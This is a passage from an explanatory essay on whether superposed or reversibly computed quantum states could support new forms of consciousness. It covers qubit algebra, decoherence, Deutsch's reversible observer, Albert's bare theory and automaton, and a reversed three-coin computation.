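# Quantum theories of mind: could superposed or reversibly computed states support new forms of consciousness?

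## Superposition, decoherence and reversible computing, and what a new form of consciousness would be

"Quantum theories of mind" is a loose name for proposals that connect consciousness with quantum physics. According to some, the brain already uses quantum effects and ordinary consciousness depends on them. Others concern minds that nobody has built yet. A mind running on a quantum computer could, in principle, be in a combination of two contradictory states, such as seeing a red screen and seeing a green one. Its operators could also run it backwards until it had lost every trace of the past hour. The question is whether either case would involve a kind of experience that no ordinary brain has. The physics needed to ask this is standard and takes only a few lines of algebra, but the philosophy is much less settled.

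### A qubit and a test for superposition

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical system with two states that a measurement can reliably tell apart, for instance two energy levels of an ion. Physicists write the two states |0⟩ and |1⟩, and the general state of the qubit is

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

This is a superposition, and a and b are its amplitudes. They can be negative or complex, and their squared sizes add up to 1. A measurement gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². The textbook collapse postulate then replaces the superposition with the part that matches the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Issues in Quantum Theory*, every state is a superposition relative to some choice of alternatives, so it is an error to sort states into superposed and not superposed. A "superposed mind" therefore means a superposition of particular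 alternatives, here distinct mental states.

As long as nothing outside disturbs the qubit, its state changes as the Schrödinger equation describes. This process, called unitary evolution, is deterministic and reversible. It is also linear, meaning that each part of a superposition changes as it would alone and the results add. Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel when they add. This combining of amplitudes is called interference.

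One example carries most of what follows. A Hadamard gate is a standard operation on a single qubit:

|0⟩ → (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2

|1⟩ → (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

Take a qubit in the equal superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. An immediate measurement gives 0 or 1 with even odds, just like a coin hidden under a cup. Now apply the Hadamard gate before measuring:

½(|0⟩ + |1⟩) + ½(|0⟩ − |1⟩) = |0⟩

The two contributions to |1⟩ are +½ and −½, and they cancel, so the measurement gives 0 every time and the qubit passes the interference test. If someone had instead set the qubit to 0 or 1 by a secret coin toss, it would pass only half the time, because the gate makes both results equally likely whichever value the qubit has. The test therefore distinguishes a superposition from a definite but unknown value.

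Next, bring in a second qubit that starts as |0⟩, and apply a controlled-NOT gate, which flips the second qubit if the first is 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. The pair is now in the state

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2

The second qubit holds a copy of the first one's value, and the two are entangled: neither has a state of its own that, put together with the other's, would give this joint state. Run the interference test on the first qubit again. The Hadamard gate gives

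½(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ − |1⟩|1⟩)

The two terms in which the first qubit is 1 no longer cancel, because they differ in the second qubit. Each of the four terms has probability ¼, so the first qubit comes out 0 half the time. It behaves exactly like the coin-tossed qubit, even though nobody has looked at the copy.

### Decoherence, and how a machine can hold it off

Decoherence occurs when an air molecule or a stray photon takes the place of the second qubit. Anything that bounces off a system in a way that depends on the system's state carries away a record of that state, and interference can no longer be seen in the system alone. Davenport and Olum (2010), in *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?*, note that an experimenter could in principle track down the escaped photons and recover the interference, but in practice could not. Both parts of the superposition remain in the equations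 after decoherence, so decoherence does not select an outcome. Each part has its own consistent set of records and is called a branch.

Large warm objects decohere very easily. Steane (2026), in *The extended Wigner's friend, many- and single-worlds and reasoning from observation*, works out the case of a 4 kg cat in a superposition of two places 10 cm apart for one second. A change in gravitational acceleration of about 10⁻³³ metres per second squared reverses the sign between the two parts, which turns a pass on the interference test into a fail. Gas inside the box is far more sensitive. Moving one hydrogen atom by a nanometre on the other side of the Milky Way would be enough to disturb it. Steane's conclusion is that people who call such an experiment merely a technical difficulty are claiming knowledge that nobody has. That seems fair for cats, and it is a warning for anyone who wants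 to do the same with a human brain. (Max Tegmark's calculation for the brain, and the replies to it, come later.)

The decoherence objection is weaker against a machine designed to protect its qubits from noise. Quantum computers decohere too, but their operators can use quantum error correction, which encodes the state of one "logical" qubit in the entanglement among many physical qubits. The machine repeatedly measures joint properties of small groups of qubits, chosen so that the results reveal where an error occurred but nothing about the encoded value. The superposition survives because the surroundings gain a record of the errors but not of the value. If the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, enlarging the code makes logical errors rarer.

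Recent machines have error rates below the threshold. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026) describes memory experiments with codes of growing size on Helios, a trapped-ion computer from the company Quantinuum. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, reports that each step up in size cut logical errors about twelvefold on average. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, puts the resulting failure rate at a record low of 0.0005%. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports that, with a different code at Helios's operating conditions, encoding the same two logical qubits in twenty physical qubits instead of ten cut errors per round 4.52-fold. These experiments stored a few qubits and ran nothing remotely like a mind, and Ivezic names speed as the current constraint. Still,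 the trend is a reason to treat a mind on a quantum computer as a hypothetical worth some care.

### Running a computation backwards

Ordinary computers throw information away all the time. An AND gate that outputs 0 could have had any of three inputs, and the output alone does not settle which. Unitary evolution allows nothing of the kind, so every gate in a quantum computer has to be reversible. The controlled-NOT gate is: apply it twice and the second flip undoes the first. In the copying example, a second controlled-NOT turns the entangled pair back into

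(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 with the second qubit at |0⟩

and the first qubit passes the interference test every time again. This is uncomputing in its smallest form. The copy existed for a while, and afterwards no trace of it remains anywhere.

Physicists first studied reversible computing because of heat. Landauer's principle, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, states that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the surroundings have to absorb the lost entropy. A reversible computation has no such minimum, but it has to store the information it would otherwise discard. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes the obvious fix, logging every step on a spare tape, and Landauer's objection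 that the tape must eventually be erased. Charles Bennett's solution is to run the computation while logging it, copy the final answer onto a separate tape, and then run the computation backwards. This removes the log and the working step by step, leaving only the input and the answer.

The reason to uncompute is stronger on a quantum computer, because leftover working acts like the second qubit in the example and ruins the interference that quantum algorithms depend on. The copied answer similarly stops parts of the superposition with different answers from interfering, though parts that share an answer still can. For a mind, the working would include its memories, so fully uncomputing it would leave no record of the mind's thoughts inside or outside the machine.

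### An observer in superposition

In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner proposed a thought experiment in which a person takes the place of the second qubit. Wigner's friend measures a qubit inside a sealed laboratory and sees 0 or 1. Wigner, outside, applies unitary evolution to the whole laboratory and gets a superposition of "0, and a friend who saw 0" and "1, and a friend who saw 1". He thought it absurd that his friend could be in a superposition and concluded that consciousness itself causes collapse. David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen have since developed this idea into a detailed theory.

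The main readings of quantum theory disagree about the friend. On many-worlds views, which go back to Hugh Everett's 1957 work, unitary evolution never stops, both parts of the superposition are equally real, and there is a friend who saw 0 and a friend who saw 1. Real-collapse theories change the equations so that superpositions of large things soon shrink to a single part, which leaves one friend with one result. Hidden-variable theories keep the whole superposition but add something to it. The best-known version adds particles that are guided by the quantum state, and their definite positions determine what the friend sees. Relational views hold that a result is definite only relative to some system, so the friend has an outcome but Wigner does not yet have one. *Respecting One's Fellow* (DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack, 2020) defends QBism, a closely related view on which an outcome is a personal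 experience of whoever makes the measurement and a quantum state expresses one person's expectations. Wigner's superposition then implies nothing strange about what his friend is experiencing.

Some of these make different predictions, so they are partly different theories and not just different interpretations of one theory. Steane credits the physicist David Deutsch with recognizing this about single-world and many-worlds views. The interference test on a whole observer, or a whole cat, would decide between those two. To show how demanding that test is, Steane points out that the apparatus would have to act on "alive" and "dead" as the Hadamard gate acts on 0 and 1. Given a dead cat, it would produce an equal superposition of a live cat and a dead one, so it would sometimes bring the cat back to life.

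### Three things a new form of consciousness could be

A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is for a person tasting coffee but presumably not for the cup. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. In the computational version, which Closer to Truth's *Bostrom's Computational Functionalism* attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, running the right computation is enough for a mind, whatever the hardware. Most of the thought experiments about quantum computers depend on this premise, because without it there is little reason to think that the machine has any experience.

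In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a 2014 talk, the computer scientist Aaronson repeats a remark by Everett's biographer Peter Byrne that to accept Everett's many-worlds interpretation, a person must first accept the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a mind is a computational process. On this view, if decoherence splits one such process into two that no longer interact, there are now two minds. Aaronson sympathizes with this but doubts that anybody knows what counts as running the computation. For example, if a computer simulates a brain three times and takes a majority vote to guard against errors, it is unclear whether that makes three minds or one. David Pearce rejects the computational view altogether, on quantum grounds. In his slides *Full Spectrum Superintelligence*, on HEDWeb, he conjectures that decoherence prevents classical computers from supporting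 unified minds at all.

Functionalism was made for computations that are in one definite state at a time, so even a convinced functionalist must extend it to cover superposed states. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's causal powers exceed those of its parts, also covers only classical states. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023) describes a two-unit system whose states, according to the theory, correspond to different experiences. Physicists could put such simple systems into a superposition today, but the paper leaves open how to interpret the superposed state.

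Three claims could fill the gap, and they are easy to run together:

1. A superposed mind has one experience with contradictory contents.
2. A superposed mind has several ordinary experiences at once, none of which includes the others.
3. Running a mind backwards gives a kind of experience of its own.

Chalmers and McQueen's *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021) gives the most careful treatment of the claim about contradictory contents. They argue that a superposed experience would differ from double vision, because somebody with double vision reports seeing an object at A and at B, whereas somebody in a superposition of seeing it at A and seeing it at B would give no such report. The remaining option is a total experience that combines the two in "some novel phenomenal mode of combination", perhaps with the amplitudes as weights. They think this option deserves the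 most consideration, but they also count the need for superposed experiences as a significant drawback of their theory. One objection is that the subject could never notice or describe the combination. They reply that some theorists already believe in experiences outside attention that nobody can report. This shows that the idea is not incoherent, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe it.

The idea of several ordinary experiences has more supporters, though they disagree about who would have them. Chalmers and McQueen's second choice is a single subject who has both experiences but no joint one. They set aside a version with several subjects as extravagant, because subjects would pop in and out of existence. Many-worlds theorists are more willing to accept several subjects. *Many-Worlds and Schroedinger's First Quantum Theory* (2009) counts two persons when an observer's brain is in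 a superposition of having read "1" and having read "2", but adds that this concerns the behaviour of matter and strictly implies nothing about experience. David Albert and Barry Loewer postulate a link between matter and experience. On their many-minds view, as *Multiplicity in Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2015) explains, brain states enter superpositions but beliefs never do, and every observer has an infinite set of minds. If any of these views is right, each experience is of a familiar kind. On a many-worlds view, everyone would already be having several such experiences, and a quantum computer would add only the chance to recombine the parts of the superposition.

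Albert also described a "bare theory" that fits neither claim. On this theory, which David Wallace discusses in *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2007), an observer who looks at Schrödinger's cat ends up in a mental state that is indefinite between seeing it alive and seeing it dead.

Asking a quantum mind what it experienced may not help. Aaronson retells a story from the physicist John Preskill in which people build a quantum computer with human-level intelligence, have it factor a huge number, and ask whether it felt itself branch into many copies or stayed one consciousness. It replies that it might have known before, "but now I just … can't remember". It had to uncompute the evidence to finish the calculation.

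In the literature on digital minds, claims of these three kinds are hard to find. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that biological minds are a small part of the space of possible minds, but they focus on mass-produced minds with very strong claims to resources. Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, suggests that a mind on a quantum computer could be more conscious than a brain. The argument is that the shorter the computer program needed to pick out an experience from the full physical history of the universe, the more consciousness there is. This claim is about the amount of consciousness, and Leuenberger works it through only for neurons and a conventional digital simulation.

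Writers on reversed computation have asked whether it would produce experience more often than they have claimed that it would. Aaronson imagines simulating a brain and then uncomputing the simulation, and lists three possible answers: the brain has the same thoughts a second time, it has them in some altered way because they run backwards in time, or it has no experience at all, since the whole procedure amounts to doing nothing. Davenport and Olum come closest to claiming that reversal produces its own experience. They describe a reversed computer as having to "unthink" its thoughts, and suggest that anyone who counts the forward half as an observer could count the backward half as a time-reversed one. Neither Aaronson nor Davenport and Olum describe what the backward half would be like, and a mind that went through it would not remember it.

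## Deutsch's reversible observer and Albert's automaton: what a mind in superposition could report and know

Preskill's quantum computer had nothing to report because it had uncomputed the evidence. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch described an observer that could report slightly more. It writes a note before its operators run it backwards, worded so that the reversal need not erase it. Two years earlier, the philosopher David Albert had asked how much such an observer could know about itself, and his answer seems at first to violate the uncertainty principle. Both arguments need only the algebra of the Hadamard and controlled-NOT gates.

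### Deutsch's experiment, register by register

Deutsch's paper, *Quantum theory as a universal physical theory*, assumes that machines will one day think as well as people do, and that one could be persuaded to take part in the experiment. Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, quote his hardware requirements. Every part of the machine that the observation affects must store its information in microscopic components that have a finite number of states and are thermally isolated from the outside world. He also suggested superconducting currents, which many quantum computers now use.

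Three registers matter. One is the qubit that the observer will look at. Another is the observer's memory, which can be in the state |ready⟩, |saw 0⟩ or |saw 1⟩, and which here stands for everything in the laboratory that the observation disturbs. The last is a note, |blank⟩ to begin with. The operators prepare the qubit in an equal superposition:

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 · |ready⟩ · |blank⟩

The observer looks. A qubit in state 0 would take the memory from |ready⟩ to |saw 0⟩, and a qubit in state 1 would take it to |saw 1⟩, so by linearity the registers are now in the state

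(|0⟩|saw 0⟩ + |1⟩|saw 1⟩)/√2 · |blank⟩

This is the position of Wigner's friend. The observer now writes "I see exactly one value" without writing which:

(|0⟩|saw 0⟩ + |1⟩|saw 1⟩)/√2 · |one value⟩

Next the operators run the measurement backwards. They act only on the qubit and the memory:

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 · |ready⟩ · |one value⟩

The memory is back in its initial state and the qubit in its original superposition, but the note still exists. Finally, the operators run the interference test on the qubit. If nothing has collapsed, the qubit passes every time.

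Now suppose that the observer's look does collapse the superposition. The state is then either |0⟩|saw 0⟩ or |1⟩|saw 1⟩, with even odds. The observer writes the same note in either case, and the reversal returns the memory to |ready⟩ as before. But the qubit is left in |0⟩ or |1⟩, so it passes only half the time. Under collapse, the chance of twenty passes in a row is (½)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

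The equal superposition is the best choice for this test. If the operators start with a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and then check for that same state, the chance of a pass under collapse is |a|⁴ + |b|⁴. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that is 82%, and it would take 70 straight passes to bring the chance under collapse down to the same one in a million.

According to *An analysis of Wigner's friend in the framework of quantum mechanics* (2025), Deutsch changed Wigner's set-up by having the outside party measure the qubit and the observer together instead of the observer alone. The interference test must measure both because the superposition is a state of the pair.

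The wording of the note matters a great deal. Had the observer written down the value, the reversal would clear the memory and leave

(|0⟩|it was 0⟩ + |1⟩|it was 1⟩)/√2 · |ready⟩

A message that records the specific outcome acts like the copied qubit, with a piece of paper as the second register, and the test passes half the time, exactly as if there had been a collapse. Brukner (2018), in *A no-go theorem for observer-independent facts*, therefore treats it as centrally important that the message contain nothing about the specific outcome. A string of failures could mean either that a collapse occurred or that the laboratory leaked, whereas a string of passes is hard to get by accident.

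### Why the note is the same in both branches

It may seem suspicious that an observer in a superposition of seeing 0 and seeing 1 can write, with no ambiguity at all, that it sees exactly one value. Linearity guarantees it. Take any question that the observer would answer "yes" after seeing 0, and would also answer "yes" after seeing 1. The answering process then makes two changes:

|0⟩|saw 0⟩|blank⟩ → |0⟩|saw 0⟩|yes⟩

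|1⟩|saw 1⟩|blank⟩ → |1⟩|saw 1⟩|yes⟩

Applied to a superposition with amplitudes a and b, the same process gives

a|0⟩|saw 0⟩|yes⟩ + b|1⟩|saw 1⟩|yes⟩ = (a|0⟩|saw 0⟩ + b|1⟩|saw 1⟩) · |yes⟩

The answer factors out, and no part of the state contains a "no". This holds whatever the amplitudes are, and would hold with a thousand branches instead of two.

The same reasoning applies to any question that both branches would answer the same way, even if it isn't about definite values. If an observer who had seen 0 and one who had seen 1 would both say that everything felt normal, the superposed observer will say so too. It will also say yes if asked whether a second look agreed with its first, or whether a colleague who also looked got the same result. But the branches give different answers to "which value did you see?", so asking it puts the answer into the superposition, along with anyone who hears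 it.

This makes Preskill's story somewhat less mysterious. Aaronson says he tells it when people ask whether the interpretation of quantum mechanics has any empirical consequences. The joke depends on the computer having forgotten, but the forgetting hardly matters, because the computer never had anything informative to report. If it had kept a diary, restricted to entries that would not disturb the factoring, each entry would have to be the same in every branch. It would therefore be whatever the computer would have written while running one branch alone. A program that outputs "I am a single consciousness" when it works on one candidate number will output the same thing when it works on all of them together.

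### What a run of successes would establish

After the experiment, the observer has a reliable record of having known one value, but the interference it has just seen requires both values to have been present. Deutsch concluded that the observer must infer that there was more than one copy of itself at the time, and that "these copies merged to form his present self". In *Comment on “‘Many Minds’ Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics by Michael Lockwood”*, he writes more generally that quantum theory "leaves no room for any doubt that multiple universes exist".

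Twenty passes would show only that the observer's look did not collapse the quantum state. Wigner would have had to take that seriously, but *Testing quantum theory with thought experiments* (2021) explains that several other views predict the same twenty passes. In pilot-wave theory, where particles have definite positions alongside the quantum state, the observer really did see just one value, and the test still always succeeds. An Everettian could answer that the pilot wave also contains an observer who saw the other value, since the total quantum state is the same on both views, but the experiment does not bear on how to interpret the wave. On relational views and QBism, the observer had an outcome from its own standpoint, while the operators were right to assign a superposition from theirs.

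*The view from a Wigner bubble* (2020) raises the same objection, arguing that Deutsch's inference from the superposition to two parallel observers depends on taking the quantum state as a direct picture of what exists. QBists don't take it that way, so they can accept the whole experiment and still reject his conclusion.

The older Copenhagen view draws one boundary between the quantum and classical worlds, the same for everyone. If the observer's memory is on the classical side, the operators cannot perform the final test, because classical things are never in superposition. If it is on the quantum side, the test succeeds, but then the machine was never an observer and its note has no meaning.

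Even collapse theories might survive, because the best-known ones make collapse negligible for microscopic systems. Deutsch asked for an observer whose affected parts are as microscopic as possible, so these theories may predict almost no collapse in it. Twenty passes would be evidence against the idea that observing or thinking triggers collapse, if we grant that the machine observes or thinks. But the test could easily miss a collapse that depends on how much matter has moved.

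After seeing 0, the observer might follow the textbook and conclude that the qubit is now 0, so the final test is equally likely to come out either way. If there is no collapse, that prediction is wrong. Steane argues that any reasoning from an observation has to allow for the chance that somebody will later erase the observation, unless the outcome has left a permanent trace somewhere in the universe. People constantly leave such traces, if only in the light that bounces off them, so the textbook inference works for them. An observer inside a well-isolated quantum computer may see a clear 0 and still be unable to use it to predict what happens next.

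Wiseman and colleagues accept the mathematics of the note but doubt that it is evidence of anything. For the reversal to work, both branches must produce the same note, down to the atoms. They do not find it credible that an observer contemplating 0 would write precisely what it would have written while contemplating 1. It might add a comma in one branch, which would be enough to ruin the interference. The observer therefore has to commit in advance to writing a fixed message at a fixed time. The change from |blank⟩ to |one value⟩ is then an operation on the note alone, which a machine with no thoughts could also perform. They consider an improvement in which a second enormous quantum computer inspects the observer's logical qubits and raises a flag if it finds that the observer is contemplating either value. But trusting the flag requires trusting the quantum description of the whole experiment,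 which makes the flag largely unnecessary.

This seems mostly right, although the note could be slightly better evidence than a button. *The view from a Wigner bubble* presents Deutsch's observer as having a sensory organ and an "introspective organ" that changes state only if the sensory organ has registered something. If the observation had failed, there would be no note. This is easy to arrange on a digital machine, where a routine can read a single bit meaning "a value is present" and ignore the rest of the machine's state. But the routine can't pass on anything about what having that value was like, because the message must leave out whatever varied with the value. The note could therefore be decent evidence that a measurement took place but very poor evidence about experience. The same paper observes that the note plays no part in the final test, and the operators would get the same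 passes without it.

The operators could get better testimony by letting the observer tell them what it saw, but *Testing quantum theory with thought experiments* describes the price. They can confirm the superposition or they can learn the value, and it appears impossible to do both in one run. Once the reversal is over, an observer without a note would probably answer that it had not started yet. (Wiseman and colleagues design a Bell-type version that lets the operators choose between the two on each run.)

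### The bare theory: a definite report and no definite belief

Deutsch inferred from the note that each copy of the observer saw one value. In a 1992 book, Albert considered what follows if one adds no copies, worlds or anything else. The result is the bare theory, which Jeffrey Barrett's *The bare theory and how to fix it* defines as the standard formulation of quantum mechanics without the collapse postulate but with the standard rule for reading states. Under that rule, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, a system has a definite value for a quantity if and only if measuring that quantity in its current state would give that value with certainty.

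Under this rule, the observer has no definite belief about which value she saw after looking, because she might give either answer when asked. But she will certainly say yes if asked whether she saw exactly one value, so she has a definite, false belief that she did. Albert, whom Bub, Clifton and Monton (1998) quote at length in *The Bare Theory Has No Clothes*, found this "amazingly cool". The observer is "radically deceived even about what her own occurrent mental state is", and the laws that put her in the superposition also produce the illusion. The same effect explains why she thinks that repeated measurements agree, and why she and her colleagues seem to get matching results.

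If the bare theory is true, a superposed mind has a peculiar mental life, but so does anyone who has ever looked at the result of a quantum measurement. Nobody has noticed because the illusion of having seen a definite result is complete. On this theory, putting a mind on a quantum computer would not give it a new kind of experience.

Bub and colleagues found a neat problem with the argument. It assumes that the observer, whom they call Eve, answers honestly when she has a definite belief, and lets linearity settle the rest. One could equally begin with honesty about *lacking* a definite belief. Let |saw 0⟩ and |saw 1⟩ now stand for Eve's two definite belief states, and take two superpositions of them:

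|huh⟩ = (|saw 0⟩ + |saw 1⟩)/√2

|wha⟩ = (|saw 0⟩ − |saw 1⟩)/√2

By the bare theory's own rule, Eve has no definite belief in either of these states, so an honest Eve should answer "no" in both. But adding them gives

|saw 0⟩ = (|huh⟩ + |wha⟩)/√2

and by linearity she now also answers "no" when she has definitely seen 0. The starting point was as reasonable as Albert's, and it produces the opposite delusion.

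Even a cleverer Eve could not answer correctly in every case. She would have to answer an honest "yes" in one of the states |saw 0⟩ and |huh⟩ and an honest "no" in the other, which would reliably tell them apart. No measurement can do this because the two states partly overlap, and unitary evolution never makes two states easier to tell apart.

Bub and colleagues don't think this alone refutes the theory. We never meet people who deny having definite beliefs about what they have just seen, so a bare theorist can say that brains happen to work the way Albert assumed. But the theory can then only accommodate our reports, not predict them. They think this is as arbitrary as the rival theories that simply declare some quantity, such as the positions of particles in the brain, to be always definite. Magnus (2004) is harsher in *The price of insisting that quantum mechanics is complete*, arguing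 that a brain state can mean "I made a definite observation" only if it goes with "yes" when that is so and with "no" when it isn't. No quantum system can satisfy both conditions, so the state that the bare theory labels "yes" doesn't have that meaning, and the theory is incoherent on its own terms.

Magnus reports the usual reply, that we have reason to expect brains to meet the condition for "yes" and little reason to think they could perform the interference measurements needed for "no". That sounds right for brains, but it doesn't carry over to a mind on a quantum computer, whose designers could wire it either way. One version would always claim to have a definite belief. Another would deny it in the superposed states, but would also deny it when it had plainly seen 0. From a quantum mind's testimony on this subject, we would mainly learn which circuit its designers had installed.

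The best-known objection to the bare theory is that, if it were true, nobody could have the evidence that would justify believing it. Barrett calls this defect empirical incoherence, and Michael Dickson says that a person could hold the theory only "on pure faith". Physicists believe quantum mechanics because of particular results, such as a run of spins that came out up, down, down. According to the bare theory there were no such results, and the physicists have only a definite belief that they got some. Under the theory, it isn't even a fact that "up" came out in, say, 49% of a series of trials. Albert showed how to recover the frequencies for infinitely many observations, but Magnus points out that this does not extend to any finite number.

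Magnus doesn't find this decisive, because a person can form a belief for bad reasons and later endorse it on reflection. But the reflection would also need grounds, and it's hard to see what those could be when the contents of every laboratory notebook are indefinite. As a theory of the actual world, the bare theory looks very unattractive. Barrett himself, in *On the nature of experience in the bare theory* (1997), answers some objections by distinguishing the sense in which the theory can account for experience from the sense in which it can't.

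Barrett thinks a less famous objection, also collected by Magnus, is the decisive one. The illusion works only if the observer definitely starts out ready to be asked whether they have a definite belief. In a universe whose quantum state never collapses, the total state almost certainly includes parts in which that observer was never born. Nobody says "yes" in those parts, so it isn't even definite that the observer believes they have a definite belief.

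Lehner (1997), in *What it feels like to be in a superposition*, starts from Everett's model of an observer and tries to do without adding worlds or minds. He argues that an observer can believe she sees a well-defined outcome while objectively being in a superposition of states in which she sees different outcomes. He constructs "subjective states" that correspond to these beliefs and argues from how they change over time. On this view, being in a superposition feels like seeing one outcome. But the view has to explain what makes it true that she has *this* belief if nothing in the total state favours it over the other one.

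Gao (2015), in *What does it feel like to be in a quantum superposition?*, agrees that there is a definite experience. He starts from the doctrine that a person's mental states depend entirely on their physical states, and concludes that the experience is neither either-or nor illusory, which contradicts the bare theory. The content of this experience is less obvious. If the mental state depends on the total physical state, and that state includes seeing 0 and seeing 1 equally, the observer would seem to have something like a combined experience, which would be new. But because of linearity, the observer would write the same note whether they had Gao's experience, Lehner's, that of one of Deutsch's copies, or the bare theory's false belief. Only a theory of how experience relates to physics could decide among them.

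### Albert's automaton and its two predictions

In his 1983 paper *On quantum-mechanical automata*, Albert put the superposed observer to a different use. He asked what it could correctly predict about itself. The simplest case has one spin, which is a qubit, and one memory. The automaton measures the spin, and the pair ends up in the familiar state, which it helps to give a name:

Φ = (|0⟩|saw 0⟩ + |1⟩|saw 1⟩)/√2

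Outside operators can now either measure the spin and get 0 or 1, or perform a joint test on the spin and the memory together, which the pair passes with certainty if it is in state Φ. One way to do the joint test is Deutsch's method of undoing the automaton's measurement and then running the interference test on the spin.

The automaton knows how the operators prepared the spin and how its own memory works, so it can calculate that the pair is in state Φ. It predicts that the joint test will succeed. In the branch where it saw 0, it also predicts that a measurement of the spin will give 0. Both predictions are right. If the operators perform the joint test, the pair always passes. If they measure the spin instead, they find the value in the automaton's memory, because the spin and the memory always match.

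No outsider could make both predictions about this pair. Suppose that somebody is certain that the spin will come out 0. Then the state they assign has to be |0⟩ together with some memory state, and the chance that such a state passes the joint test is at most one half. It reaches one half when the memory is in |saw 0⟩, as this shows:

|0⟩|saw 0⟩ = (Φ + Φ′)/√2, where Φ′ = (|0⟩|saw 0⟩ − |1⟩|saw 1⟩)/√2

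Someone who is certain that the joint test will succeed has to assign the state Φ, which makes the two possible spin results equally likely. The spin and the outcome of the joint test are incompatible quantities, like a particle's position and momentum. The automaton seems to get around this limit because it is part of the system it is predicting.

The automaton can't pass on its ability to predict both results. If it tells the operators "0", they hold a record of the value outside the pair, and the chance that the joint test gives the predicted result drops to one half. It can announce its prediction for the joint test, because that prediction is the same in both branches. So the outsiders can learn everything the automaton knows except the value, which it must withhold to preserve its advantage.

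If the operators measure the spin first, they find 0, as predicted, which leaves the pair in |0⟩|saw 0⟩. The joint test then succeeds only half the time, so the automaton's second prediction no longer holds.

In the other order, the joint test succeeds with certainty and leaves the pair in state Φ. (Deutsch's method erases the automaton's memory, so the operators have to redo its measurement afterwards to restore Φ.) The operators then measure the spin and get 0 or 1 with even odds, and the result agrees with whatever the memory contains at that moment. No record can show whether the result also agrees with what the memory contained before the joint test, because any record of the earlier value would have spoiled the test.

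*The view from a Wigner bubble* describes a case in which the later memory is poor evidence of what the observer saw. The operators prepare the spin in state 0, so the automaton certainly sees 0. They then measure whether the pair is in Φ or Φ′. Each result is equally likely, and in both states the memory reads "saw 1" half the time, in agreement with the spin. An observer who definitely saw 0 therefore has an even chance of remembering 1. The paper uses this case against Veronika Baumann and Časlav Brukner's formula for the joint probability of what an observer saw and what the operators later find. If the observer applied the formula to its own result, it would get only even odds of seeing 0, and only if the operators went on to make the joint measurement. Their future choice would seem to affect what the observer sees now. The paper's more ordinary explanation is that the formula gives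 the probability of what someone would find in the memory later.

Each of the automaton's predictions is correct if the operators make that measurement next, but the automaton isn't justified in predicting that they will find 0 and then a pass. *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) argues that an observer can predict and measure the values of both quantities but can't know both at once, contrary to the usual conclusions about self-measurement.

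How much special knowledge the automaton has depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, the prediction "the spin is 0" concerns the automaton's own branch, while "the pair is in state Φ" concerns all the branches together. Knowing both is no stranger than knowing a building's floor plan and which room you are in. On the pilot-wave theory, the automaton's memory reflects a value that the spin measurement really had. On the bare theory, the automaton has no definite belief that the spin is 0, only a definite belief that it has some definite belief about the spin, so it loses half of its special knowledge.

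The automaton can make a pair of correct predictions that nobody outside could make and that it can't pass on intact. Calling this a new kind of knowledge seems a bit generous, since each prediction is ordinary and only the combination is unusual. It is even less of a new experience. In the branch where the automaton saw 0, it has whatever experience goes with seeing 0. Its prediction about the joint test comes from a calculation that the operators can do equally well, and it gives the automaton no access to the branch where it saw 1.

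In *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata*, Yurov builds on Albert's results to make a more ambitious claim, that such an automaton could "understand" both a formal system and a Gödel proposition that can't be obtained within that system. Yurov argues against the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that the human ability to do this requires new physics, but also draws a second conclusion in Penrose's favour. Making the two predictions doesn't by itself amount to proving anything, so Yurov's argument needs much more than Albert's result.

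## Running a mind backwards: whether a reversed computation is experienced

In Deutsch's experiment, the experimenters run the observer's measurement backwards. His argument doesn't depend on what, if anything, the observer experiences during the reversal. Aaronson asks what a simulated brain would experience, if anything, while its computation is being undone. Its thoughts could happen again, happen in an altered form or not be experienced at all, and each answer assumes something different about how experience depends on physical processes.

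### A three-coin automaton

A simple automaton shows what a reversal changes. It looks at three coins, which lie heads, tails, heads, and has a counter and three memory cells, all starting at 0. At each step it raises the counter by one and, if the coin with that number shows heads, flips the memory cell with that number. To run backwards, it flips the current coin's cell if that coin shows heads, then lowers the counter by one. A second flip undoes the first, so each backward step reverses a forward one.

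| Laboratory time | Direction | Counter | Memory | Coins it could report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | 000 | none |
| 1 | forwards | 1 | 100 | heads |
| 2 | forwards | 2 | 100 | heads, tails |
| 3 | forwards | 3 | 101 | heads, tails, heads |
| 4 | backwards | 2 | 100 | heads, tails |
| 5 | backwards | 1 | 100 | heads |
| 6 | backwards | 0 | 000 | none |

The automaton's state at time 4 is identical to its state at time 2. It recorded the third coin a moment earlier, but no trace of that record remains. If asked, it would say that it had seen two coins and was about to look at another.

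So a mind run backwards can't revisit its past while remembering what happened since, because each earlier state is restored without those memories. It couldn't notice the reversal either. If its thoughts depended on a signal that it was running backwards, they would differ from its thoughts during the forward run, and the machine would no longer be retracing its steps.

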